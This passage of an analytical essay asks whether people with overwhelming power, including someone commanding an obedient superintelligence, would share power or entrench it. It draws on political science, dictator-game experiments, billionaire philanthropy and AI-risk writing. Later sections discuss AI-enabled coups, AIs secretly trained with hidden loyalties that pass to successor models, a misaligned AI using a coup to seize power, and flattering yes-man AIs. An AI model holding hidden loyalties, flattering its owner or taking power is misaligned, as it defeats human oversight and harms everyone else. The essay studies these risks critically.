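Mistakes are easy to find in hindsight, because any ruler who lost power must have done something that looks unwise afterwards. Treisman studied only cases in which democracy did arrive, so he can't say how often the same mistakes did a ruler no harm. As a check, a research assistant who hadn't seen his results classified 14 randomly chosen cases and also found mistakes in 12 of them. Treisman found at least two mistakes in half of all the cases, so striking out one wouldn't change how those cases are classified. He makes no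 general causal claim.

If he is even roughly right, most of these rulers shared power because they misjudged their enemies, their allies or their own popularity, so the spread of democracy is weaker evidence for stable benevolence than it seems. A ruler with much better information would make fewer such mistakes.

### Conceding in order to win

Some ruling parties seem to have accepted democracy because they expected to do well in it. In *The Strength to Concede*, Slater and Wong (2013) studied this pattern in Asia, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. They argue that a strong party is most likely to concede shortly after its power has peaked, when it has seen warnings such as protests or a disappointing election but still has the money, organisation and record in office to win a fair vote.

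Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, allowed competitive elections while it was still strong enough to win them. It had ruled under martial law since 1949 and was one of the richest political parties in the world. In 1986 President Chiang Ching-kuo let opponents form a party, although new parties were still illegal, and he lifted martial law the next year. After his death in 1988, his successor Lee Teng-hui introduced full elections for the legislature. Lee then won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54% of the vote. The Kuomintang held the presidency until 2000 and won it back in 2008.

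Treisman accepts that a party which democratises because it expects to dominate has not made a mistake, but he reads Taiwan differently. He counts Lee among the leaders whose colleagues chose them to protect a regime that they then undermined. Members of the Kuomintang's old guard were so angry that the party expelled Lee after his term ended. The dates fit Slater and Wong's account of how the reforms began, since Chiang took the first steps himself, but they fit Treisman's account slightly better on how far the reforms went.

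Confidence alone wouldn't have been a reason to hold elections. Suppose governing is worth 100 units to a party, being in opposition is worth 40, and being destroyed is worth 0. If the party expects to win 80% of elections, democracy is worth 88. Refusing to hold elections is worth 100 if there is no risk of an uprising. If there is a 15% chance that refusing leads to an uprising that destroys the party, refusing is worth only 85, and the party does better to concede. Confidence reduces what the party expects to lose by conceding, but without the threat of an uprising it would still do better to refuse.

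The fear can come from abroad. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017) argues that autocrats who introduce multiparty elections weigh the international rewards against the risk of losing control. Taiwan's government depended on American arms and had lost US diplomatic recognition in 1979, so it had good reason to want support in Congress.

### How rule entrenches itself

Rulers who avoid these mistakes can often use their power to make themselves harder to remove, which political scientists call entrenchment. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik divides a dictator's problems into controlling the people he rules and sharing power with the allies who help him rule them. The allies are usually the greater danger. Of 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups by insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed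 32.

Allies can keep a dictator to his bargain only if they can credibly threaten to overthrow him. The dictator therefore tries to gain power in small steps, such as putting a loyal officer in charge of a regiment. Each step might be harmless, and a failed coup could be fatal, so the allies hesitate. If they hesitate too often, the dictator becomes strong enough that no coup could succeed, and after that he shares power only if he chooses to. Stalin, for example, began as one member of a collective leadership and later had many of the others shot. Svolik thinks that regular meetings of a ruling committee help because they make it harder for the dictator to cheat unnoticed.

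How a ruler treats everyone else depends on how many supporters he needs to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) calls these supporters the winning coalition, and the larger group he could draw them from the selectorate. The coalition is around half the voters in a democracy, but may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping his supporters happy. He can give each of them $1 million if his coalition has 100 people, but only $100 if it has a million. If the same money could instead pay for clean water worth $200 to everyone in the country, he would do better to hand out cash with the small coalition and provide the water with the large one, even if he were no kinder.

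A small coalition chosen from a large selectorate is also very loyal. If a coalition has 100 members and a new ruler could choose his own 100 from 10,000 candidates, a member who helps overthrow the old ruler has roughly a 1% chance of a lasting place in the next coalition. With only 200 candidates, the chance would be 50%. A ruler whose supporters are easy to replace can pay them less and keep the rest for himself. Rulers therefore have reason to shrink the coalition and enlarge the pool of possible replacements, for example by holding elections that they always win.

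This theory fits the broad difference between democracies and dictatorships fairly well, though it assumes leaders want only to stay in office, and some clearly have other aims. It also suggests that if a ruler needed very few people, public benefits would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to provide them.

Treisman (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, finds that economic growth helps the current leader survive in the short run. Higher income usually leads to democracy only 10 to 20 years later, after that leader has left office, because leaders become more conservative the longer they rule and newer ones are more willing to reform. If an actor never aged or retired, no newer one would replace it.

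### Everyone needed someone

Even the most secure of these rulers depended on other people. Truman couldn't have bombed Moscow without aircrews, foreign bases and money from Congress. To put down riots, the British elite relied on soldiers whose families didn't have the vote. Stalin had to trust his bodyguards. All of them could lose power, through a Soviet bomb, a mutiny, a coup or an election.

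The United States in the nineteenth century needed farmers and soldiers, but by then it had little need of the Native nations whose land it was taking, and they had almost no way to threaten it. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to overwhelming power over a particular group, and that group lost nearly everything. But it is only one case, and a richer actor might not want land as badly as the settlers did.

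No ruler in history has been able to do without soldiers, workers and supporters altogether, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how such a ruler would behave. Many rulers in these cases shared because they needed someone's help or feared someone's revolt, but very few kept sharing control once neither reason applied.

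## Does power make people more selfish?

We can't easily tell from the historical cases whether power itself made rulers selfish. Stalin may have been ruthless before he joined the Soviet leadership, the struggle for the top may have made him so, or he may have become worse once nobody could stop him.

Three separate effects could make powerful people differ from everyone else. Selection is the difference between people who seek power and those who don't. The contest for power may then harden the seekers or eliminate the more scrupulous ones. Possession is the effect of holding power on anyone, however they got it.

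Some invented numbers show how these effects can add up. Suppose 10% of people would plunder the helpless, and they are five times as likely as everyone else to seek power. They then make up 36% of those who seek it. If they are also twice as likely as other seekers to win it, they make up 53% of the winners. If holding power then turns a quarter of the other winners into plunderers, 64% of those in power plunder.

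Experimenters can isolate the effect of having power by assigning it at random. The people who receive it are then no greedier to begin with, on average, than those who don't, and they haven't fought for it. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these experiments about the effects of selection or of the contest for power.

### Dividing money with a stranger

The simplest experiment of this kind is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another. The recipient has no say, so a purely selfish dictator would give nothing. Researchers have also tried the game on language models.

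*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than 600 versions of the experiment. Roughly a third of dictators gave nothing, but the average gift was about 28% of the money. This looks like good evidence for the compassion that Hume called the only check on the strong.

The gifts depend heavily on the circumstances, however. In an earlier experiment that hid each dictator's choice even from the experimenter, about 40% of dictators still shared. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, suspected that people were generous because the money was a windfall, so they had dictators earn it first by answering test questions. When their choices were also hidden from everyone, about 95% of these dictators kept everything.

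It isn't clear how much of this was due to secrecy. Bolton and his co-authors tested directly whether anonymity explains how much dictators give and found no evidence that it does. The feeling of having earned the money probably matters more. Someone who has worked or fought for a position may feel entitled to whatever comes with it, so this is the closest the dictator game comes to showing an effect of the contest, although answering test questions for half an hour is a very mild contest.

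### When the dictator can also take

In the ordinary dictator game, the dictator can't take anything the recipient already has. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money as well as give it. He gave students at the University of Maryland $5 each, and gave the dictators another $5, which they could share in steps of 50 cents. Some dictators could only give, some could also take $1 from the recipient, and some could also take up to $5, which was everything the recipient had. In a final version, both players first earned their money by spending 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity.

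| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of dictators who gave fell from 71% to 10% when they also had the option of taking money. If they had given because they wanted the stranger to have more, this option should have affected only those who would otherwise have given nothing, since anyone who preferred giving $1 to giving nothing could still give $1. List suggests that people use the range of options to judge what is expected of them. Giving a dollar is a way not to look entirely selfish, even to oneself, when the meanest option is to give nothing, but giving nothing already looks fairly decent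 when the dictator could take everything.

When List let dictators take up to $5 of unearned money from the other player, at least half took $4.50 or more. This result is the most relevant to overwhelming power, because an actor nobody can resist can always take. People who give in the ordinary dictator game are already barred from taking the other player's money, but a dominant actor may face no such rule.

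The dictators behaved much better when both players had earned their money. Only 3 of the 47 gave anything, but another 31 neither gave nor took, so nearly three quarters left the stranger's pay alone. That is encouraging, because people living under a dominant actor may need only to be left what they have. But the other 13, more than a quarter, took something, and people living under a single all-powerful ruler would depend on how that one ruler behaved.

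Respect for other people's property is also easier to argue away than it seems. Settlers who took Native land often claimed that its owners had not used it properly.

Engel's analysis found no significant effect on giving when dictators could also take money from the other player. *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014) repeated the analysis and traced that result to how he had coded the option. It confirmed most of his other results but found that the option clearly reduces giving.

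*Taking games* (Flage, 2025) combines 39 experiments, with 7,262 decisions, on a version in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. Dictators left the recipient 35.5% of it on average, compared with 27.5% when they started with the money themselves. This is compatible with List's result, because List added options that left the recipient worse off, whereas the taking game changes who starts with the money but keeps the same possible final divisions. People seem to hesitate a little before taking what belongs to someone else, especially if the other person has earned it. Even so, the dictators took almost two thirds of the money. They also took less when the payoffs were hypothetical, so we should be wary of what people say they would do with power.

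### More followers and more options

Every dictator has complete power over the recipient, so these games can't show what happens when someone's power grows. In *Does power corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis had students supervise workers in a simulated business. Some could raise or cut workers' pay and dismiss them, while others could only persuade them. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and wanted less contact with them, though the workers performed equally well in both groups. These results concern attitudes more than greed, but they suggest one way that power could weaken compassion. If a manager believes that people work only because he makes them, he may stop thinking that they deserve much credit or reward.

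Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, measured greed more directly, with real money. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders and the rest to be followers. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by cutting it by 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by cutting follower pay by 180, and some had three followers instead of one.

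Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of enriching themselves at the group's expense. The chance was 61% for those with three followers, 59% for those with a fourth option and 78% for those with both. Leaders got more or less power at random, so the extra power must have caused the difference.

This could happen without power changing anyone's character. A leader whose conscience stops him from robbing people for less than 100 points would refuse to do it for 50 and agree to do it for 150. Having three followers instead of one may also have made leaders feel less guilty, because the experimenters kept the total loss the same, so each follower lost only a third as much. More power made exploitation more profitable and the harm to each victim smaller, and either could explain the result.

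To predict what a dominant actor would do, we need to know whether power changes a leader's character or only increases his temptation, though the difference matters little to his followers. If power destroys compassion, even a ruler with nothing to gain by robbing people might mistreat them. If it only increases temptation, a ruler who already had everything he wanted might leave them alone.

The second experiment followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the participants what a responsible leader would do. Only 3% chose the option of enriching the leader at the follower's expense, and the experimenters announced the results to everyone. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All started with one follower and could gain 50 points by leaving that follower with 10 points instead of 70. At the second stage, 72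 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers. At the third, those 72 leaders also received a new option that gained them 150 points and left each follower with 10.

Leaders whose power grew were much more likely to break the rule they had endorsed. Among those who had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't exploit people, 47% of the low-power group never exploited anyone in the last two stages, compared with 19% of the high-power group. In the high-power group, the estimated chance that a leader would exploit people in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. It stayed at around 14% in the low-power group. The first rise could have been due to chance, so most of the evidence comes from the third stage, when exploitation also became three times as profitable.

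Leaders who had scored high for honesty on a personality test exploited people less at first, but additional power affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. The effect of power was strongest in leaders with high testosterone, but that result comes from one experiment with many other variables, so it needs independent confirmation.

A later experiment, *Does power corrupt the mind?*, separated having power over more people from having more options to choose from. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. Leaders with more options behaved more selfishly, but changes in their moral reasoning did not explain this. These results fit the idea that much of power's corrupting effect comes from the temptation that more options create, although having more followers may also affect how leaders think.

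The leaders in these experiments held power for only minutes, and none of them could have someone arrested. The experiments therefore can't test whether fully secure power would improve people in time, or whether decades of flattery would make them worse. They do show that ordinary students, who had neither sought nor fought for power, became more willing to exploit others when they had more power.

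### Whether character makes a difference

Power might also bring out whatever character a person already has. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with less selfish behaviour in people who saw being moral as an important part of their identity, and with more selfish behaviour in people who did not. Power also seemed to make the first group more aware of the moral side of a situation and the second group less aware.

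If this is right, selection matters even more than it did with the invented numbers, because power would widen the gap between good and bad rulers. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not protect Bendahan's leaders. The findings may differ partly because moral identity and honesty are different traits. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over other people's pay. The second kind of evidence seems more relevant to an actor that really can take everything.

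Another reason to be cautious about studies of feeling powerful is that many try to create the feeling by asking people to remember a time when they had power, and some well-known results obtained this way have not held up. One was that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's perspective. *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated ten psychology experiments with students at many universities, found no sign of this effect. "Power posing", in which people adopt an expansive posture, also failed to change hormones or risk-taking when researchers repeated the experiment with a larger sample.

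Some of the best-known evidence that wealth makes people selfish has also failed to replicate. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that people in more expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians at crossings in California. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) repeated both observations in the Netherlands and found no such pattern. A large review of research on social class, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2025, found that people of higher class were, if anything, very slightly more helpful and generous. So money in general doesn't seem to make people selfish.

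### Millionaires with a hundred euros

Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, had people with at least €1 million in the bank play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split €100 and the other has no say. When the recipient had a low income, the millionaires gave away about 70% on average, compared with the 28% typical of other studies. They gave less when the recipient had some power over them, in a version where the recipient could reject an unfair offer and leave both players with nothing.

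This is the most encouraging result for stable benevolence, because it resembles the case in which a rich actor can help the weak and hardly notice the loss. For someone with €1 million, €100 is one ten-thousandth of their wealth. However, the money was a windfall, the millionaires could not take anything from the recipient, and they knew that researchers were studying them.

The experiment shows how millionaires behave after the combined effects of selection, competing for wealth and having it, at least when being generous means giving up so little. It can't show what wealth itself does to people, because wealth wasn't assigned at random, and some of the millionaires may have been generous before they were rich.

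### How much billionaires give away

Most of the 400 richest Americans, however, have given away less than 5% of their wealth, according to *Forbes* magazine's annual ratings of their giving. *Forbes* doesn't count money that is still in their foundations.

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its very rich signatories promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, though nobody can enforce the promise. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reports that the first American signatories who were still billionaires had more than doubled their wealth since 2010, even after inflation. Among living signatories, the institute counted only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, as having fulfilled the pledge.

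That comparison is a little harsh, since the pledge lets people wait until they die to give, and someone whose investments do well can give a lot and still become richer. If a fortune of $10 billion grows by 8% a year and its owner gives away 3% of it every year, which is generous by ordinary standards, it will still double to about $20 billion in 15 years. But a signatory doesn't have to give up anything while he is alive, so his pledge isn't yet good evidence of what he will do.

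The institute estimated that about 80% of what the first signatories had given went to private foundations. A billionaire who puts money into his own foundation can no longer legally spend it on personal luxuries, but he keeps much of the power that came with it. He can usually choose the trustees, sit on the board and decide which causes receive support. American law requires such a foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year. If its investments earn 7%, it can do this forever without shrinking.

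Giving to a foundation can still do enormous good, and people who receive vaccines probably don't mind who sits on the board. In the terms used at the start, though, the founder shares wealth and keeps control. The recipients have no vote on what the foundation does next, and they can't make him keep funding vaccines if he loses interest.

A few very rich people have gone further. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion, much of it secretly, and closed his foundation in 2020 once its money was spent. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend all its money and close by the end of 2045. Donors who spend everything within a fixed time give up both the money and future control over it, though they still decide who receives it. But Feeney and Gates lived in a society that protected their remaining property and safety whether or not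 they were billionaires. A ruler who gave up control might lose that protection too.

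## Would the people in command of an obedient AI share or entrench themselves?

Unlike Feeney and Gates, someone commanding an obedient AI that had overpowered every rival wouldn't need other people's laws and police to protect him. He could give away nearly everything the AI produced and stay just as safe, as long as he kept the AI itself.

Seth Herd, who expects developers to try obedience before value alignment, debated a user named cousin_it on LessWrong in 2026 about what a person in command of an obedient AI would do. They rewrote their statements about ten times over a month, each answering the other's latest draft, and still disagreed when they published them.

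### Why security might improve a ruler

Herd blames most of the suffering under past rulers on fear, greed and ignorance. Every ruler could lose power, and many expected that they and their families would die if they did. Rivalry pushed them to squeeze their subjects for money and soldiers. Their advisers lied to them. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple the region's meat output. He did it by slaughtering so many animals that output then collapsed, and he killed himself the next year. Herd suspects that mismanagement and false reports of this kind killed far more people under dictators than malice did.

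A loyal superintelligence could remove all three causes. It would protect the ruler, produce more than he could use and tell him the truth whenever he asked. How he treated people would then depend only on what he wanted. Herd thinks nearly everyone wishes others more good than harm, and a ruler who did would only have to tell the AI to make people's lives better. This is the argument about the small share with a better premise, because most humans care a little about strangers, while nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all.

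Herd also thinks that secure power "probably purifies". A ruler would have centuries to reflect, would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and could ask the AI whether they had a point. He could be a hero as easily as a villain, and most people would rather be a hero. Herd expects most rulers to end up wanting freedom and well-being for everyone, while keeping much of the universe for their own projects. If one person holds such power, Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99% and the chance of very bad ones at 1–10%.

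Herd concedes that the contest for power favours bad people and makes them worse. He also accepts that the early years could be rough, and that a ruler might gather flatterers or order the AI to soften its answers. Even a decent ruler might make a moral mistake and never correct it, such as failing to recognise that some AIs can suffer. Herd calls his predictions far too uncertain to bet the future on, and would rather that nobody built an obedient AI, or that developers built a value-aligned one instead.

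Herd defends one-person rule only because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that can invent new weapons or build a better AI. Cousin_it disagrees, arguing that defences improve too, so if someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure. He adds that India had regular famines under British rule, and that they stopped when Indians governed themselves. Herd replies that defence would have to win in every kind of conflict, and that the surveillance needed to guarantee this would concentrate power anyway.

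### The same king, two peoples

Cousin_it thinks rulers treat people worse when those people are less able to hold them to account. Leopold II was a fairly good king to the Belgians while his agents were brutalising the Congolese. His character can't explain the difference, because the same man ruled both.

Leopold needed people's labour to get rubber, though, while the owner of a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's. Cousin_it answers that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either. But it did want their land, and a ruler with whole galaxies might not want ours. So cousin_it also considers a ruler rich enough to spare plenty for his favourite creatures, and asks why we would be his favourites. He could design creatures he liked more, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

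Even a ruler who sincerely wanted to improve everyone might try to convert gay people or create a "New Soviet Man", and nobody could stop him. Cousin_it doubts that the AI would talk him out of it, because rulers want yes-men and would want a yes-man AI. As evidence, he cites the American government's demand that Anthropic not restrict how the government used the company's Claude models. Herd thinks a superintelligence wouldn't flatter anyone by accident, and that a ruler who ordered it to would remember having done so. That seems a weak safeguard, because the ruler could give the order once, after a bad day, and find that he preferred the flattery.

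In the discussion that followed, cousin_it pointed out that rich societies could easily prevent homelessness but don't. He thinks history sets a low upper limit on how good people are by nature. Herd replied that in a rich enough world, even a tiny share given away would be enormous. Billionaires' giving today is consistent with either view, since their gifts are large in dollars but small as a share of their wealth.

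If several people command rival AIs, cousin_it expects those who care least about ordinary people to win, because commanders who use resources to help ordinary people have less left for the contest. Herd largely agrees that such rivalry is dangerous, which is one of his reasons for preferring a single ruler.

### Comfort, admiration and advice

One commenter objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often grow morally because something has gone wrong in their lives, though they usually try to distract themselves first. A ruler with a superintelligence would never run out of distractions. The commenter imagined giving the AI to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and never faces a difficulty unless he asks for one. It would be surprising if he grew into the best version of himself.

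Herd replies to this kind of worry that a ruler has a very long time in which to ask for help in becoming wiser. If he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking on any given day, he will almost certainly ask within 20 years. But if he also has a 3 in 1,000 chance each day of asking for a change to his mind that permanently ends his curiosity, the request for wisdom comes first only a quarter of the time. More time would barely improve those odds, because he can't undo the mistake once he makes it.

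Another commenter pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them, so a dictator might want to control culture to protect his reputation. Herd accepts that this desire would remain but thinks it could help, since the simplest way to win people's approval is to give them what they want. He also mentions that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of the ruler. Herd says this need not be very harmful in itself, but many people would call it one of the worst things a ruler could do to them.

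How the AI presents choices could also steer its owner. It might point out contradictions in what he says and encourage him to resolve them, which is roughly what Herd hopes for. It could equally tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. The values of whoever trained the AI would then matter even if it obeyed every order.

Herd answered that his argument doesn't depend on rulers changing their values, because average human values with enough power and intelligence behind them would already do a lot of good. This is the stronger half of his case. The other half, that security improves people, is much harder to support because nobody in an experiment or in history has had the kind of security he describes.

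### What rulers needed people for

Herd and cousin_it agree that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need nobody's help. Herd thinks this frees the ruler to be kind. But not needing help also removes the main reason many rulers have had for sharing anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets serve people largely because they need people to run. People steer these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. But a government that needs taxes also has reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has reason to extend political rights. Even autocrats need most people to cooperate most of the time. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

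Money works similarly. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60% of its income. Businesses make coffee for people because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI did the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Technology companies, for example, have done their programmers' laundry because they needed programmers. Governments have stronger versions of the same motive.

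The "curse" in their title refers to countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that gets its money that way gains little by educating anyone beyond the few people who operate the wells. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect of this kind, because oil still needs some workers and eventually runs out. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

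Oil countries differ in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine describe how the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, both had one autocrat for decades afterwards, and both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

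Herd could say that this shows how much depends on the ruler. Eibl and Hertog argue instead that generous autocrats in such countries were buying off people who might revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power. If they're right, an autocrat whose AI could detect and stop any revolt would no longer have that reason to share the oil wealth.

Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country is still a democracy. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, so a rich democracy that suddenly didn't need its workers might also keep sharing. People whose wants are nearly satisfied may see little point in risking a coup for more. But Norway is only one country, and it still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people to work.

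Modern societies also support many people they don't need, including prisoners and people too disabled to work. This is real evidence of generosity, but the voters who pay for that support may one day need it themselves, and no single person can cancel it.

Some of today's arguments for sharing rely on fear. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving billionaires "a pragmatic argument" for higher taxes on AI wealth. If they don't support a good version, he wrote, they'll get a bad one "designed by a mob". His argument resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites extended the vote, and it works only while billionaires still have reason to fear the public.

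### A coup without soldiers

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Coups have always needed many people to go along with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse.

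They describe three dangers. First, the leader of a state or a company might replace its staff with AIs loyal to him personally rather than to the law or the organisation. Second, someone might secretly train AIs to serve him while they appear to serve everyone, and those AIs could pass on the loyalty if they helped to build the next generation. Third, a small group might have sole access to AIs much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, much as a laboratory has its newest model before the public does.

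A head of state could use these advantages to gradually dismantle courts and elections. A general could use military robots to take the capital. A company could secretly build its own force. The paper recommends that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems.

A coup might still be difficult. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that governments will have many chances to step in before AI becomes that powerful, and might require AIs to obey the government over the company that made them. Power might also be spread over so many AI companies and smaller institutions that nobody could gain control of most of it. But a government that could command every company's AI might use that control to seize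 power itself.

The plotters would also take a risk by trusting AIs to seize power for them, because they couldn't easily have many people check those AIs without spreading the secret. An attempted coup might therefore give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take power for itself, and the plotters might learn too late that their AI wasn't obedient.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower path that doesn't require a conspiracy. A company that lets AI make its decisions moves faster than one that waits for human approval, so competitors follow. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, those companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and each step makes the next harder to prevent.

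People might stay rich for a long time while this happened, living on investments or state payments in a booming economy, though a growing part of that economy would serve purposes other than their own. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. Suppose a household has $50,000 a year and needs $20,000 of that for the energy, food and land that a decent life requires. If competition from data centres raises those prices tenfold, the household can't pay for them, even if films, medical advice and software have become almost free.

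The people at the top may not remain in command either. An executive who checks every decision the AIs make loses to a competitor who doesn't, and if both stop checking, the AIs run both companies. The owners could still be legally in charge of a process that nobody was directing, and their willingness to share would matter only if they could still change that process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is somewhat doubtful, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and long supply chains, all of which need working institutions. If AI damaged those institutions badly enough, its progress might stall. That would be a different kind of disaster, but it might leave people with some control. The objection weakens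 once AIs can run the factories and repair the power lines themselves.

### Rule that doesn't end

Even the most secure dictators have eventually died, and many lost power to their own allies first. An obedient AI could change this. AI police and soldiers wouldn't defect. AI could read every message and watch every camera, which no secret police has ever had enough staff to do. If medicine stopped ageing, or the ruler had his mind uploaded to a computer, there would be no succession to fight over. He could also leave an AI in charge to pursue his goals after he died.

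Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) conclude in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if they had enough power to defend themselves. Human institutions drift from their original goals because each generation understands the founders a little differently, but an AI system could keep an exact record of those goals, or a copy of the mind that held them, and consult it in new cases.

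Computers already protect data in this way. If one copy of a goal has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted each year, it will probably contain an error after a million years. If an AI instead keeps three copies and repairs any that differs from the other two, an error survives only when two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that happening in a million years is about three in a million if the failures are independent. More copies reduce it further.

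An exact copy of the goals isn't enough if the AI misinterprets them, so developers would first have to solve alignment. If the AI is obedient, they have largely done that already. The main remaining threats would be natural disasters and alien civilisations.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, adds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people may gain the power to fix their own values by altering their minds directly, and to design successors who share them. Herd thinks a secure ruler wouldn't do this, because he would give up his freedom to change his mind. Herd may be right about the ruler's values, but his argument doesn't extend to the ruler's position, since someone who wants to stay free to change his mind has good reason to make sure that nobody can remove him.

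In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether bargaining could produce a good future even if few people cared much about doing good. Someone who wants distant galaxies for altruistic reasons could trade with someone who wants only a splendid life nearby, and both could get nearly everything they want. Such bargaining requires many people to have something to trade, so if one person holds all the power, everyone else's values count only as much as he lets them.

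### A tenth of a percent

Suppose an obedient AI expands the world economy to a million times its present size, which I take to be about $100 trillion a year. If energy use grew in proportion, this would need only about a twenty-millionth of the Sun's power. If the ruler kept 99.9% of the output and divided the rest equally among 8 billion people, each would get $12.5 million a year.

Herd is obviously right that the ruler could be generous with almost no loss of material comfort. He gives up a thousandth of his income, and everyone on Earth gets $12.5 million a year. He still has about 8 trillion times as much as anyone else, but people that rich might not mind much.

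But they would have no way to keep the money if he changed his mind. They couldn't pressure him by striking, because he doesn't need their work. Saving wouldn't protect them, since the AI could take their savings as easily as it could stop the payments. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the ruler cuts them off for good, through boredom, anger or some new belief. The payments then have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, they still have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A ruler who lives for millions of years would have to be far more consistent than that for the payments to be likely to last his lifetime.

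Raising the payments to 10% of the economy would give everyone $1.25 billion a year but leave them just as dependent. To make them secure, the ruler would have to let them control something he couldn't take back, such as part of the AI's computing power or a veto over its orders. That would reduce his own security, which Herd thinks is what makes him kind. So the conditions that encourage him to share wealth also discourage him from sharing control.

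The size of the share may also matter more in the very long run. As far as anyone knows, the universe's resources are finite, and living things use them up. A civilisation with 0.1% of them would have to support fewer people or last for less time than it could with an equal share.

### When the ruler enjoys cruelty

Even if a ruler could easily be generous, that wouldn't help people the ruler wants to harm, because cruelty would be just as easy. Unlike an indifferent ruler, who might neglect people, a sadistic one would have a reason to keep them alive in order to hurt them.

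In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) use "malevolent" for people who score very high on psychopathy, narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had many of these traits, and that such people are more likely than others to seek power and to get it. They propose research on tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, since clever manipulators can fake their answers to a questionnaire.

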